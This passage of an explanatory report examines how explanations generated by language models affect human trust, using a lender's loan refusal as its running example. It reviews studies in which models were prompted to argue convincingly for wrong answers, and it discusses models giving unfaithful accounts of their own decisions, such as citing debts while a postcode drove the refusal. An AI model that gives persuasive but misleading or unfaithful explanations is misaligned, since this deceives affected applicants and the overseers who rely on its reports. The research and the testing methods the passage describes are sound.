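Three people might want to know why the lender's model declined an application. A loan officer wants to check whether the refusal was right, the applicant wants to challenge it, and a developer wants to find out whether the model has a fault. The reply about debts is more useful to some of them than to others.

### Helping a person judge an answer

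The loan officer needs an explanation that helps tell wrong decisions from right ones. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this by showing people explanations of answers already known to be right or wrong.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told models to convince readers that the second-best answer to a commonsense question was definitely correct. For example, GPT-3.5 had to argue for "trouble" as the answer to what a government sometimes has too much of. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the argument. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. The "before" ratings should have been similar, since nobody had read an argument yet, but they differed by more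 than any model's arguments changed them, so the results are a poor guide to which model is most persuasive.

Arguments for a right answer can also make people doubt it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for and against 200 answers to commonsense questions, half of them wrong. The team collected 3,000 ratings from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments. Supporting arguments raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.45 to 0.47 points, depending on the dataset, and lowered that of right answers by 0.26 to 0.44. The team suggests that people become less sure of something obvious when they see someone argue for it.

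On questions about social situations, right answers scored about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones when people saw no argument. The gap shrank to about 1.0 when they read the supporting argument and was no larger when they read both sides.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used questions from subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. Each of 205 people saw 40 answers with explanations, and 30 of the answers were wrong. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The explanation was the main reason in about 65% of cases.

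| Main reason for the rating | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. But nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added.

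In all three studies, the researchers told the model which answer to defend. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, instead used DeepSeek R1's answers to hard exam problems in science and mathematics. Half of the answers were correct. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, judged whether the answers were correct.

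| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation (47.3%), followed by the groups that saw one-sided arguments (43.9%) and two-sided ones (40.9%), yet the paper concludes that one-sided explanations increase it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the difference between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

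Participants' opinions of the explanations are another reason for caution. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of R1's own reasoning in 56.5% of cases.

The loan officer could ask the model for the best case against the refusal as well as the case for it. This takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Two-sided arguments may have helped people with problems they couldn't solve. But they made commonsense answers harder to tell apart in the study by Palta and colleagues.

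### Explanations as arguments to examine

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that current tests can establish faithfulness. In an opinion paper, they propose that people treat prompted explanations as arguments to examine critically, not as accounts of how the model decided. For instance, a medical model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge explanations by *actionability*, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. Researchers could measure this by comparing people's accuracy, workload and harmful overrides with and without the explanations. The paper does not test the proposal.

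They also set the condition that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". This is compatible with treating explanations as mere arguments, because the loan officer and the applicant use the explanation differently. The loan officer can check the claim about debts against the form, and high debts may be a good reason to refuse the loan even if they didn't affect the model's decision. The applicant has to rely on the explanation as a description of the model. If the decision was actually based on their postcode, they may spend a year paying off debts, reapply from the same postcode and be refused again.

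### Contesting a decision

An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what actually led to it. The main European authority is the Court of Justice of the EU's February 2025 decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit assessment firm told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", but the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy.

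The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court added that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

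This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation.

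It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives a general start date of 2 August 2026 and lists no exception for Article 86. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. As worded, the right already applies, but a lender could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk yet. The regulation also largely exempts systems already in use on 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that date.

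In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific, principal reasons they were refused credit. A creditor can't simply state that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered. If the creditor used a scoring system, it can't leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

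None of these texts mentions explanations that a language model writes about its own decisions, so applying them to the mortgage example requires some inference:

- **The GDPR.** The reply about debts is concise and intelligible, but it doesn't describe what the model actually did with the applicant's data. "A different postcode would have led to approval" comes much closer, and the lender would learn this by rerunning the form.
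- **Article 86.** A postcode that reversed the decision would presumably be one of its main elements. The model may also not know its own role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer can overrule it, so the lender would have to add that.
- **Regulation B.** High debts are a specific reason, but the reply leaves out a principal one. Adding the postcode would make the notice more accurate, but it would not make the refusal lawful and could expose the lender to a discrimination claim.

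The lender therefore shouldn't copy a prompted explanation into a refusal letter without testing it. The model could still help write the letter once the lender has the results of the reruns. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend safeguards for this kind of rewriting, such as a fixed output format and a step that checks the text against the original findings.

A self-explaining model would give the lender a more reliable starting point, but its raw output might not satisfy the Court of Justice either, because a long list of concept scores could be as hard for an applicant to understand as a formula.

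### Finding faults in a model

A developer can use a prompted explanation without trusting it, by treating it as a hypothesis and testing it with reruns of the model. If the explanation is wrong, the developer has wasted a few reruns, whereas an applicant who acts on it might lose a year.

Suppose the model's explanation is that it refuses anyone whose debts take up more than 40% of their income. The developer can look for past applicants above that level whom the model approved, or rerun refused applications with debts lowered to 35%. If the model still refuses many of them, something else must be influencing its decisions, and the developer can compare the approved and refused forms to find it. An inaccurate explanation can still be useful here if it is specific enough to test. For example, swapping the genders in the dilemma about the car was enough to refute GPT-5.2's explanation.

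*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that changing one factor at a time can miss factors that work in combination, so the developer should also try changing debts and postcode together. But if a test case differs too much from the original, the explanation may not give an observer enough information to predict the model's answer. The paper takes an example from earlier research in which a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the same model would say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would also need to know the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

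The paper's measure of *relative risk* can help the developer find the factors that explanations describe worst:

Relative risk = share of misleading explanations when the factor changes / share when it stays the same

If explanations were highly misleading for 12% of pairs of applications with different postcodes and 6% of pairs with the same postcode, the relative risk would be 2. The relative risk for education was about 1.4 in the income test described earlier.

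Postcodes may never appear in the model's explanations, so the developer also needs hypotheses from other sources. A list of factors that should never affect a mortgage decision would be a sensible first source.

### When the other approaches are worth their price

Prompted explanations and reruns are good enough for most of these purposes of the lender's. Fine-tuning and self-explaining models are worthwhile in narrower cases, although no study has compared all three approaches on the same decisions.

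Fine-tuning makes most sense when the lender has the same question about very many decisions and expects to keep the model for a long time. At the prices given earlier, testing five entries on each of a million forms would cost at least $120,000. Collecting 6,000 measured examples, training an explainer on them and running it on all the forms would cost less than $10,000, if the lender had access to a suitable model.

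The explainer would still make mistakes. The best result on the questions about hints was 83.4% fully correct, which is not accurate enough for a refusal letter. It might be enough for choosing which refusals to rerun, although the lender should also rerun a random sample of the others to find what the explainer misses. Fine-tuning could be even more useful where reruns are slow or impractical, such as when an AI agent makes a decision after hours of work.

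A self-explaining model is worth building when the lender must account for every decision and a short list of concepts can describe the inputs. Mortgage applications suit this approach well. The lender could build a small model that uses debts, income, employment and deposit, and leave out the postcode. It would then need to check that none of the remaining concepts acts as a proxy for location, and that the new model is accurate enough to replace the old one.

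A self-explaining model would be much harder to justify for a general assistant that drafts letters or answers customers' questions. Nobody could list in advance all the concepts the assistant would need, and training a model like Steerling-8B would cost far more than checking the few answers that matter most.
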